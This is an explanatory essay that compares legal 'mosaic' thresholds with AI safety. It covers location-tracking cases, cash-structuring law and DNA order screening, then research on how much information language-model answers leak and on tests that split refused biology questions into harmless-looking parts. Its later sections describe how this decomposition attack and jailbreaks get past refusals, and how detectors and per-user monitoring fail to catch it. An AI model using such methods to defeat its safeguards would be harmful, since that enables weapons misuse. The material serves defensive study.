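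In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, and it left shorter periods for another case. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One phone company handed over 127 days of records, and a court had ordered another to hand over seven. The seven-day figure came from that order, and nobody had shown that a week of records reveals something that six days do not.

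The law professor Orin Kerr had already warned in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that the theory would be hard to apply, because courts would first have to answer a long list of new questions and technology would change too quickly for the answers to last. Suppose officers follow a suspect's car for two days, obtain three days of phone records and then read a month of road-toll records. A court would have to decide whether to add these together, how many toll records equal a day of phone records, and whether a week's pause restarts the count. Officers would need the answers beforehand, because tracking that was lawful on Monday could become an unlawful search by Friday even if they had done nothing different. Kerr wanted courts to keep judging each step separately.

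*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020), a response to Kerr, discusses how some lower courts accepted the mosaic theory after *Carpenter* while others rejected it.

Alito had answered this kind of objection in *Jones* by saying that police who are unsure whether they have crossed the line can always apply for a warrant. This works well when they have enough evidence to get one, because the uncertainty then adds only some paperwork. It works less well early in an investigation, when they may not have enough evidence and the unclear line determines whether they can use the records at all.

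Another reply is that researchers could measure where the line falls. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin and three colleagues from law and computer science used machine learning to ask whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. Such a measurement would at least give a reason for choosing one number over another, which *Carpenter* did not. But the answer would depend on the software, and the permitted period would keep shrinking as software got better at drawing inferences. Kerr criticised this paper too.

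### Two hours in *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court dropped the seven-day figure in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data about the phones in a given area at a given time. Google gave them an hour of location data, without names, for phones within 150 metres of the credit union. It then supplied two hours of data for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

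The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected any exception for short periods, and a sixth agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan noted that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. Fourth Amendment protection has also never depended on how much the police find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. And because the police can choose which two hours to request after the fact, from a database that covers everyone's past movements, asking for a short period does little to limit their power.

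In a footnote, Kagan listed the questions that any fixed allowance would raise. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for a whole morning of data, skip half an hour, and then ask for the whole afternoon? Would state and federal investigations of the same crime get six hours each? Kagan thought such questions about the time window and whose requests to count together would "keep defendants and judges guessing for years to come." Kerr had a similar complaint about the mosaic theory, but he wanted to judge each step separately, which had usually left short periods of tracking in public unrestricted. The Court instead set the threshold for phone location data at zero.

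This avoided giving police an incentive to fit their requests to a published allowance. If they had known that six hours of data required no warrant, they would have had good reason to request exactly six hours, and perhaps to make a second request for another six.

A limit in days would also have been a poor measure of what the records reveal. The phone-mast records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 points a day, each placing the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Google's Location History recorded about 720 points a day, to within around 20 metres, so a single day of it contained slightly more points than a week of the *Carpenter* records (707), and far more precise ones. De Montjoye and colleagues needed only four points to single out 95% of the people in their phone data. Two hours of Google's data contains about 60, though many will show a phone that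 hasn't moved.

The length of a record still matters because a warrant must limit the time and area it covers, so a judge considers duration case by case when the police apply for one. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was properly limited.

Tokson (2026), in *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*, welcomed the ruling but thought the Court went too far in criticising limits based on duration. In Tokson's example, it is clearly lawful for a police officer to photograph a house from the pavement, but it may not be lawful to hide a sophisticated camera on a utility pole and watch the same house for months. A threshold of zero would make the photograph a search too, while judging each moment separately would permit the camera. Courts still need a way to decide how long such surveillance can last, which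 *Chatrie* does not provide.

The ruling also changed little for the database at issue, because Google had already moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Police had sent such warrants to other companies, but Google was the only one known to have responded.

### Dollars in cash

Bank records have much less constitutional protection than phone location records. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips they give to a bank, and in *Chatrie* it distinguished that ruling without overturning it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, a bank must report to the Treasury, without being asked, whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The bank must add together transactions that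 it knows are by or for the same person on the same business day.

| Cash deposits by one person | Must the bank report them? |
|---|---|
| $10,000 on Monday | No, because the total must exceed $10,000 |
| $6,000 on Monday morning and $5,000 that afternoon, at two branches of one bank | Yes, if the bank knows that both are for the same person |
| $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday | No, because each day counts separately |
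| $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at another, both on Monday | No, because each bank counts only its own |

The rule is crude, but exceeding the limit has mild consequences. The report is not an accusation, and the customer keeps the money. Banks file about 20 million of these reports a year, many of them about shops and restaurants that take a lot of cash. Errors this frequent are acceptable if exceeding the limit only creates a record.

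The rule is also easy to avoid, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to structure transactions, meaning to divide them up to avoid the report, across any number of days and banks. Someone with $47,500 in cash who deposits $9,500 on each of five days so that the bank won't report it commits this crime, even though no day's total exceeds the limit. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,500 a day and deposits it every evening has done nothing wrong, although the two bank statements are identical. The offence covers transactions that the reporting rule would not add together because of when they were made or whose they were, but only if the customer intended to avoid the report.

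Intention is difficult to prove, and the amount of proof required by law has changed. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and wanted to pay in cash without a report, so he went to several local banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that a person knew about the reports and tried to avoid them.

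This made it easier to convict money launderers, but it also put people with nothing to hide at risk of losing their money. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. Hinders had kept deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her that it saved the bank paperwork. The IRS also took about $446,000 from the Hirsch brothers, who supplied convenience stores on Long Island. Their accountant had advised them to make smaller deposits after banks closed their accounts because of the paperwork. The government charged none of them with a crime, but it could take the money through civil forfeiture, which is directed at property rather than its owner. It dropped its claim against Hinders in 2014 and returned the Hirsches' money in 2015.

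In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of the IRS's structuring cases and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting IRS seizures for structuring to money that came from an illegal source or that somebody structured to conceal another crime.

The published limit helped cause this problem. Money launderers kept their deposits below $10,000, and so did people who wanted to avoid the paperwork, so a deposit of $9,900 came to look more suspicious than one of $11,000. Investigators who searched for that pattern found both groups. A secret limit would have made such deposits less common, but thousands of banks would have needed to know it, so it would not have stayed secret for long.

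Inflation can also make a fixed dollar limit stricter without anyone deciding to change it. The cash limit has been $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that sum bought what more than $70,000 buys today, so a rule that once applied to very large transactions now covers the purchase of a used car.

### Letters of DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, written as letters that stand for chemical units called nucleotides. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the purpose of the order. Policy has to set a minimum length for this comparison because very short stretches also occur in harmless DNA.

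A lower minimum length for screening can catch some divided orders without any sharing of records, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose printers must watch for a banned poem of four verses, each 150 letters long. If they check only passages of 200 letters or more, a customer can buy one verse from each of four printers and nobody will check any of them. If they check passages of 50 letters or more, each printer will recognise its own verse without knowing about the other three. But if they check passages of 12 letters, innocent phrases such as "in the morning" will constantly trigger false alarms. DNA screening involves the same trade-off because dangerous organisms share many short stretches of DNA with harmless relatives.

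American policy on screening DNA orders has moved slowly from checking stretches of 200 letters towards checking stretches of 50. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a revision in 2023. The revised guidance recommended checking every stretch of 50 letters, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's office for emergency preparedness. A 2024 framework for federally funded research kept the minimum at 200, which was due to change on October 13, 2026, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, but they had not done so when the October 2026 date passed.

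The White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Recipients of federal funding for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. Laboratory machines that make DNA on site must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

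As of December 2026, most of this is still to come, because the policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who spend their own money. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, and bills to do so are pending in both chambers. The policy's reach abroad is also uncertain. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers, which could spread screening without a treaty.

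### Orders divided among suppliers

Even with a lower minimum, somebody could still divide a dangerous sequence into many short orders from different suppliers, according to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supports the new policy. Wang (2026) reports his criticism in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage by the journal *Science*. The policy counts the letters in each order separately and has no running total across orders or suppliers that such a customer could exceed.

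Divided orders are hard to detect even when screening is good. Each supplier knows only its own orders, just as each bank counts only its own deposits, and a company that runs an AI assistant may not know that one person is using several accounts. Honest laboratories also spread their purchases across suppliers to save money or get faster delivery. Sequences can be valuable trade secrets, so customers do not want suppliers to show them to competitors. Some pieces are also harmless on their own. In the printers' case, a printer who received only a verse that the poet had borrowed from a well-known hymn would be right to print it.

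An open letter of June 2026 proposes mandatory recordkeeping for DNA orders as one safeguard. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. They argue that records would help when no sequence looks worrying on its own, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know somebody can trace their orders.

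This would be useful after an attack or a tip-off, when investigators know whose orders to look at. The new policy's eight years of records serve the same purpose. But records kept separately by each supplier will not stop a divided order that nobody yet suspects, and the threat of being traced may not deter somebody who uses a false identity or doesn't expect to survive.

To stop a split order beforehand, somebody would have to compare records between suppliers. A commentary in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, lists information-sharing to deal with split orders among the measures on which recent proposals agree. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a report with recommendations for the industry, raises the question of how suppliers or third parties could detect orders divided among several companies. The third-party screeners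 in the new policy are an obvious place to start, because a screener that works for ten suppliers could see all ten suppliers' orders. The policy requires screeners to report flagged orders, but a piece that looks harmless would not be flagged. To catch it, screeners would also have to keep the unflagged orders and compare each new order with everything the same customer, or a group of customers, had bought before. This would create a large database of confidential research that would be worth stealing.

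Publishing the minimum length, like publishing the $10,000 limit, lets a malicious customer know what to stay below. The government can hardly hide the rule, because researchers and suppliers need to know it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) propose that policies and disclosures make it hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Every attempt would then be risky, even for someone who knows the rules.

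The new policy partly works against this aim. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the government will publish a list of approved suppliers so that researchers know where they may buy. A supplier missing from the list may still screen carefully, but its absence suggests that it might not. If Congress required all suppliers to screen, the list would reveal much less.

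Congress could also copy the law on cash and make it a crime to divide an order so as to avoid screening. This would apply across suppliers and over any period, without a new numerical limit. But researchers order short pieces of DNA every day for ordinary reasons, and their purchase records could look like those of someone trying to stay below the limit. Prosecutors would again have to work out what the customer intended, and the cases of Hinders and the Hirsch brothers are a reason to require proof of a harmful purpose from the start.

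## A leakage limit for answers from language models

Computer scientists, mostly at the University of Toronto, have tried to write a limit for AI assistants based on how much a person learns from the answers, by adapting the mathematics behind the census's privacy budget. Other limits use quantities that are easy to count, such as days of location records, dollars in cash or letters of DNA, but these don't measure what anyone learns.

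Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, pointed out that a filter judges one output at a time, while a user can collect permitted outputs in separate conversations and combine them. They called this a "mosaic prompt" and concluded that no filter can guarantee safety without severely restricting the model's usefulness. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure the information leaked this way and a limit on it. They hope AI safety will follow privacy research, which moved from removing names to limiting total privacy loss.

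### The inferential adversary

Most safety tests check whether a user can make a model produce a forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues call someone who tries this a security adversary. The attempt either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the forbidden text appears. An inferential adversary wants to know something, and succeeds to the extent that the model's permitted answers make them more confident of it, even if no forbidden text appears.

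Suppose an assistant knows that a surprise party will be held at an ice rink, one of four possible venues, and must not tell the guest of honour. A security adversary tries to make the assistant write "the ice rink". An inferential adversary asks what to wear, learns that gloves would be sensible, and infers that the party is at the rink. A filter that searches for venue names would miss the advice about gloves, even though that advice reveals the venue.

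### Measuring a leak

Glukhov and colleagues measure the change in what the person believes. If p is the probability the person gave to the right answer beforehand, and p′ is the probability they give it afterwards, the "impermissible information leakage" is:

leak = p′ × log(p′ / p)

The guest starts with four equally likely venues, so p is 0.25. If the advice about gloves raises this probability to 0.9, the ratio is 3.6, its natural logarithm is about 1.28, and the leak is 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15 nats (about 1.66 bits). A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

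Multiplying by p′ gives more weight to leaks that leave the person confident. Without it, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would count the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold, even though the person still has almost no idea after the second. Multiplying by p′ makes the first leak 1.98 and the second 0.02.

If a question has several harmful answers, the measure adds up the leaks for all of them. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it leaves out the harmless answers. A guest who becomes certain that the party is at the museum has changed their beliefs a lot but has not learned the secret, so Glukhov and colleagues do not count the change as a leak. That makes sense for a company that only wants to prevent harm, but it also means that an assistant can get a perfect score by lying.

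### A limit over twelve questions

The proposed limit has two numbers, k and ε. A defence meets the limit if no set of k questions can leak more than ε, averaged over the possible answers, about any listed harmful question. This must hold for everyone whose starting beliefs are in a listed set.

Nobody could check this directly for a real assistant. With only 1,000 possible questions, there are about 2 × 10²⁷ different sets of 12. Glukhov and colleagues therefore limit the leak from each single answer to ε and use a composition theorem to bound the total:

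total leak ≤ k × ε + D

D measures the dependence between answers, meaning how much each answer after the first would reveal about the earlier ones to somebody who already knew the secret. If these answers would reveal nothing, D is zero and the leaks add up like the epsilons of the ten tables. The theorem adapts a result about databases from Nuradha and Goldfeld's *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022). It assumes the defence has no memory of earlier answers, because a user can start a new conversation for every question.

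Glukhov and colleagues illustrate a possible defence with randomised response, a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. For each question, the assistant returns its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The choice does not depend on the answer's content, so a blank reveals nothing, unlike the refusal that gave away Cal's salary. The probability t is the permitted leak per answer divided by the leak from the worst possible answer, capped at 1.

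Glukhov and colleagues do not recommend a value for ε, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose a company allows a total leak of 0.1 over 12 questions, the worst answer leaks 1.15, and D is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.1 / 12, or about 0.0083. Dividing this by 1.15 gives t = 0.0072, so the assistant would answer about 0.7% of such questions, or one in 138.

The limit requires this strictness because a guest can ask the same question 12 times, which gives an 8.4% chance of getting at least one real answer. Multiplying that chance by 1.15 gives an average leak of 0.096, just below the permitted 0.1.

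### The cost to honest users

Under randomised response, honest users lose exactly as much as anyone else. If blanks are useless to them, the assistant keeps a fraction t of its usefulness on the questions covered, or 0.7% in this example.

A cleverer defence might do better, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem about every defence that limits the leak from a single answer to ε. It treats usefulness as the amount an honest user can learn:

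honest user's gain ≤ ε + U + V

U is the uncertainty that someone who already knew the answer to the harmful question would still have about the honest user's question. V is the information the assistant's reply reveals about the harmless answers to the harmful question. The theorem applies to every harmful question and starting belief on the company's lists, so the smallest result sets the limit.

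For example, a caterer needs to know whether the party is indoors or outdoors, and two of the four venues are indoors. Anybody who knows the venue also knows the answer, so U is zero. Naming any venue would count as harmful, so V is zero too. The caterer can therefore learn at most ε, which at 0.0083 is about 1% of the 0.69 nats needed to settle the question. But if a florist wants to know the host's favourite flower, knowing the venue would not help, so U is as large as the florist's whole uncertainty and the theorem imposes no loss.

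Limiting leakage makes an assistant less useful to honest users when they need the same knowledge as malicious users, because the assistant cannot tell the two groups apart. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences "will also inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". Their theorem supports this where the two groups need much of the same knowledge, as they often do in computer security, where defenders study the same weaknesses as attackers. It does not show that a defence must make an assistant worse at unrelated tasks.

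One way to raise the ceiling under V is to give replies that make the adversary more confident of a harmless answer. But if the harmful question has only one right answer, the harmless answers are all wrong, and the assistant would have to mislead people, including the caterer, who would go to the museum.

### Why the dependence term matters

In the two-coin example, the secret S is whether two flips differ. Suppose an assistant will report either flip, and either value of S would be harmful to know. Someone who learns one flip still gives each value of S a probability of 0.5, so the leak is zero. If they learn the other flip too, they are certain of S, and the leak is 1 × log(1 / 0.5), or 0.69 nats.

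If the assistant answers only these two questions, even the worst single answer leaks nothing. Randomised response would then set t to 1 and always report both flips, however small a leak the company meant to allow.

The composition theorem covers this case only because its bound includes D. Somebody who already knows that the flips differ can work out the second flip from the first, so D is 0.69. With ε at zero, the bound is 0 + 0.69, which equals the true leak. A company that checked each answer separately and ignored D would believe it had leaked nothing.

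Glukhov and colleagues state that D is zero if the model's answers are independent, or deterministic, given the answer to the harmful question. The coin flips meet neither condition. Given that the flips differ, the first could still be 0 or 1, so the flips are not deterministic. The second must be the opposite of the first, so they are not independent.

"Deterministic" here means that the secret determines the answers. An assistant that reports the same flip every time is deterministic in the everyday sense, but the person asking does not know how the coins landed, so D is still 0.69. A company that relied on the everyday sense would calculate a bound of zero for two answers that reveal the whole secret.

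The condition is also very restrictive when read correctly. If every answer to the harmful question counts as harmful and the model's answers are independent given the secret, then answers that reveal nothing separately also reveal nothing together. The condition that lets a company ignore D therefore excludes complementary pieces, which reveal something only in combination and are the hardest part of the mosaic effect.

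### Where the addition fails

Even when D is zero, the leaks do not always add up as the theorem states. Ordinary reasoning by elimination provides a counterexample.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has options A, B and C, and only A would be harmful to know. A person thinks all three are equally likely to be right. The assistant will only say whether B is right and whether C is right. The right option determines both replies, so D is zero, and the theorem implies that asking both questions leaks at most twice as much as asking one.

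- Asking only about B rules it out two-thirds of the time, which raises the person's belief in A from 1/3 to 1/2. The average leak is 2/3 × 1/2 × log(1.5), or 0.135. The same is true of asking only about C.
- Asking about both rules out both a third of the time, which makes the person certain of A. The average leak is 1/3 × 1 × log(3), or 0.366.

Twice 0.135 is 0.270, which is less than 0.366, so the bound fails.

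The problem arises because the measure leaves out the harmless options. Nuradha and Goldfeld use ordinary mutual information, which includes all three options, and their version of the sum works. Each reply carries 0.64 nats, so two could provide up to 1.27, which is more than the 1.10 needed to settle the question. The proof by Glukhov and colleagues relies on a quantity that can't be negative when summed over every option but can be when summed over only the harmful ones. In this example, the sum over the harmful options is −0.096.

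A company could fix the limit by capping ordinary mutual information, which is never smaller than the harmful part. But it would then have to count a guest's mistaken confidence in the museum as a leak, and it would refuse even more often.

### Why the census losses add up

The Census Bureau did not need a term like D. Nuradha and Goldfeld explain that the term disappears when the secrets being compared are whole databases, as in differential privacy. Once the complete dataset is fixed, only the fresh noise in each result can vary. Knowing where the party is, in contrast, leaves open almost everything else an assistant might say.

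*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the addition can fail badly without this property. The paper studies privacy rules in which a publisher lists the secrets to protect and the beliefs an adversary might start with, much as the leakage limit requires.

One of their examples works with three coins. Suppose the flips are 1, 0 and 1, and each flip is on the list of secrets. Every time somebody runs a program, it picks one of two true statements at random:

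- The second flip differs from the first, and the third matches it.
- The number of 1s is even.

After either statement alone, each flip is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the measured leak is zero. The comparison leaves only the sequences 101 and 010, and the count then rules out 010. On average, it takes three runs to reveal all the flips. Adding more secrets to the list would not have helped, because every flip was already on it.

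Bai and colleagues prove that such losses add up reliably, even after further processing of the results, only if the publisher also imposes constraints like those of differential privacy. Their proof uses a stricter, worst-case definition of leakage, so it does not show what a limit on the average leak would require. But the three-coin failure applies under both definitions, because a single run does not change anyone's beliefs about any one flip.

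Such constraints would be hard to impose on an assistant. An exact answer has no finite epsilon, and people mostly want exact answers. Differential privacy also permits the release of general facts, such as the average that revealed Terry Gross's height. The harmful questions that worry AI companies are often about general facts, such as how something works. A limit on those answers would have to withhold the kind of knowledge that differential privacy allows a statistical office to publish.

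### Listing the harmful questions

The Bureau's method limited the effect of a whole census record on anything it published, so the Bureau did not have to predict which questions people would ask about the record. A company using the leakage limit must list the harmful questions and the harmful answers to each in advance, and the limit does not apply to unlisted dangers. A longer list covers more dangers, but it may reduce the most that honest users may learn and can never increase it.

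A leakage limit is easier to check for multiple-choice questions, where a tester can ask how strongly someone believes in each of four options, but many harmful questions have no fixed set of answers. If any program that behaves in a certain way counts as a harmful answer, there are infinitely many harmful answers. *LLM Censorship* uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but antivirus companies face a practical version of the same problem.

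Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning, which trains a model to lose selected knowledge, could one day provide the guarantee. Unlearning would also need a list of what to remove, and for complementary pieces that list would consist of facts that are harmless by themselves.

### What the person already knows

The same reply leaks different amounts to different people. This table shows how much a reply leaks if it leaves someone 90% confident of the right answer, and how often the assistant could give that reply under the limit of 0.1 over 12 questions.

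| Belief beforehand | Leak in nats | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.05 | 0.2% |
| 25% | 1.15 | 0.7% |
| 85% | 0.05 | 16% |

The company cannot see what a user believes, so it has to plan for a range of people, and the least informed person in that range determines the refusal rate. This may be the wrong person to plan for. Someone who is already 85% sure may be much closer to doing harm, yet removing their remaining doubt counts as a small leak under this measure.

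If the range included well-informed people, a check on single answers would notice the leak in the coin example, because either flip leaks 0.69 nats to somebody who already knows the other. But for almost any fact, we can imagine somebody who lacks only that one. Bai and colleagues find the same trade-off in their setting. If the publisher allows for every possible starting belief, the rule becomes differential privacy and the losses add up, but the results are useless.

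The theorems also assume a person who draws every conclusion that the evidence supports. Such a person would learn nothing from the note in the time capsule example, though it could save a real newcomer years of work. An assistant could therefore stay within the limit while giving the kind of help that Judge Warren feared from Morland's article.

### An average can hide complete leaks

The leakage limit applies only to an average, whereas differential privacy holds for every possible result, with a tiny allowance for exceptions. Under randomised response, for example, most people get a blank and a few get the whole answer. Nuradha and Goldfeld note that a guarantee based on mutual information is weaker than differential privacy.

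If adversaries each ask 12 questions and have an 8.4% chance of success, about 84 of every 1,000 would get a complete answer even though the company kept to its limit. That might be acceptable when the secret is a surprise party, but not when it could cause a disaster if one person learned it and posted it online.

The Bureau avoided this by adding noise for everyone. A company could likewise make its assistant's answers vaguer instead of withholding them. But an answer like "somewhere cold" might be precise enough for the guest of honour's purposes as well as the caterer's. Vagueness also doesn't work for instructions that have to be exact.

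Randomness also causes a problem for honest users who need one particular answer. A survey researcher can correct for randomised replies because the randomness averages out over thousands of respondents. A user with one question has nothing to average, and would have to ask it 138 times to expect one reply.

### New accounts

The calculation allowed each person 12 questions. Someone with ten accounts gets 120, which raises the chance of a real answer from 8.4% to 58% and the average leak to 0.67 nats, nearly seven times the limit. With 100 accounts, they are almost certain to get one.

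An AI company could set one limit for all its users combined, as the Bureau did for its readers. But if users asked a million such questions under a total limit of 0.1, the assistant could answer each with a probability of only about one in 11.5 million, so it would almost certainly answer none of them.

A leakage limit set by one company also doesn't count what users learn elsewhere. Bai and colleagues assume that a single trusted curator holds the confidential data and controls every release, as the Bureau did, but much of the information an assistant can provide is also available in libraries and from other companies' models.

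Remembering past answers would solve part of the problem. Nuradha and Goldfeld show that if a publisher measures each loss given everything it has already released, the losses add up with no dependence term. In the two-coin example, reporting the first flip would leak zero and reporting the second would leak 0.69, so an assistant that remembered reporting the first could refuse to report the second. To apply this to a real user, the company would need to know which accounts belong to the same person and what that person had already learned. *LLM Censorship* therefore recommends treating the problem as a computer security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what they do.

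## Tests of language models with questions split into harmless-looking parts

Companies have to monitor what users ask because the leakage measure does not give them a workable limit for exact answers. How well monitoring works depends on how much people gain from answers to harmless-looking questions and how reliably a detector can identify those questions. To measure both, researchers have split tasks that models refuse into questions that look harmless on their own, then combined the answers.

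### Uplift over a weaker model

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, considered an attacker with access to two models. The strong model refuses harmful requests, while the weak one will answer anything but knows much less. They defined uplift as what the strong model adds:

uplift = score with the strong model's help − score of the weak model alone

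The score is the percentage of harmful questions that the attacker answers correctly. If the weak model scores 25% alone and 60% with help, the uplift is 35 percentage points. If it scores 60% both alone and with help, the uplift is zero, however many answers the strong model supplied.

Most earlier tests could not measure this, because their questions were too easy or models did not refuse them. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions to be harder and more harmful, and kept only those that passed three filters.

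| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,800 |
| Three capable models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models are wrong in at least four of five attempts | 50 |

The starting number of candidates is uncertain because the paper's appendix describes three batches totaling 7,500. By either count, about 1% or fewer remained.

Only 4% of the 1,227 questions passed the last filter. If the weak models had guessed among four options, they would have been wrong at least four times out of five on about 63% of the questions. So free models could find the right answer at least some of the time for most of the biology questions that Claude refused, and the refusal offered little protection.

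### Direct and divided questions

Brown and colleagues asked seven strong models the 50 questions directly, with several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), and in divided form. For the divided questions, a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, combined the answers.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
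| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting the questions made the most difference for GPT-5, which refused almost all of them when asked directly but answered 48.3% of the parts. It made little difference for o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions.

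The uplift is about 26 points, measured from the weak model's score on these questions, which was close to chance, to GPT-5's 50.6%. GPT-5's rise from 1.3% overstates the uplift because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, which puts its direct score far below the 25% that anyone could get by guessing. The uplift would be slightly lower if the attacker could instead have the weak model answer the parts as well, since Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% that way.

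Dividing a question into parts helps because it avoids refusals. Brown and colleagues tested whether it instead helps by making a model reason more thoroughly. They used WMDP questions, which models answer without refusing, and found that dividing them lowered the score.

The uplift also depends heavily on which weak model the attacker has. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with stronger open-weight models. Qwen3-235B got 73% of the questions right both alone and with GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B gained ten points with help, and Llama 3.1 405B gained 37, partly because it had refused some questions when asked directly. An attacker who can run a good open-weight model may therefore get little from a guarded one, and the uplift will shrink as open-weight models improve, even if the guarded model stays the same.

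### Detecting single prompts

A detector gives each prompt a score for how suspicious it looks. Researchers often summarise its performance with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores prompts at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

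Brown and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful if it was part of one of their refused questions, and harmless if it was part of an ordinary WMDP question. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.60 on these prompts, only slightly better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised its AUC to 0.76 for the divided questions and 0.89 for the jailbreaks.

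Most real traffic would be easier to sort, because few people ask an assistant about microbiology. But those who do are mostly students and scientists, and a company has to tell them apart from an attacker. Better training can also help only to a degree, because some parts of a harmful question contain nothing harmful and count as harmful only because they came from that question. A detector that reads one of these parts alone can't identify the harm, just as the reviewer who sees only one of the two coins can't.

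### Keeping a record for each user

Stateful monitoring, which evaluates a request together with the same user's earlier ones, gives a detector more evidence. A simple version checks only each user's most recent prompts, so enough harmless questions will push older prompts out of the set being checked. Brown and colleagues instead scored every prompt separately and kept a record of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, regardless of age. A classifier then used the whole record to label the user as harmful or not.

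The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small Llama Guard as the classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a much larger model. At an AUC of 0.86, the larger classifier will rank a randomly chosen innocent user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacker about one time in seven.

The record depends on each harmful prompt looking at least slightly more suspicious than most harmless ones, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. This suits additive pieces, because each carries some of the harm. Purely complementary pieces would get the same scores as harmless prompts, so they might never enter the record, leaving the classifier with nothing to combine.

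The AUC also does not show how many innocent people a detector flags, because it does not depend on how rare attackers are. Brown and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which varies with how rare attackers are. They mixed in more and more harmless prompts and required the detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases (90% recall).

| Harmful share of prompts | Precision, single prompts | Precision, user records |
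|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
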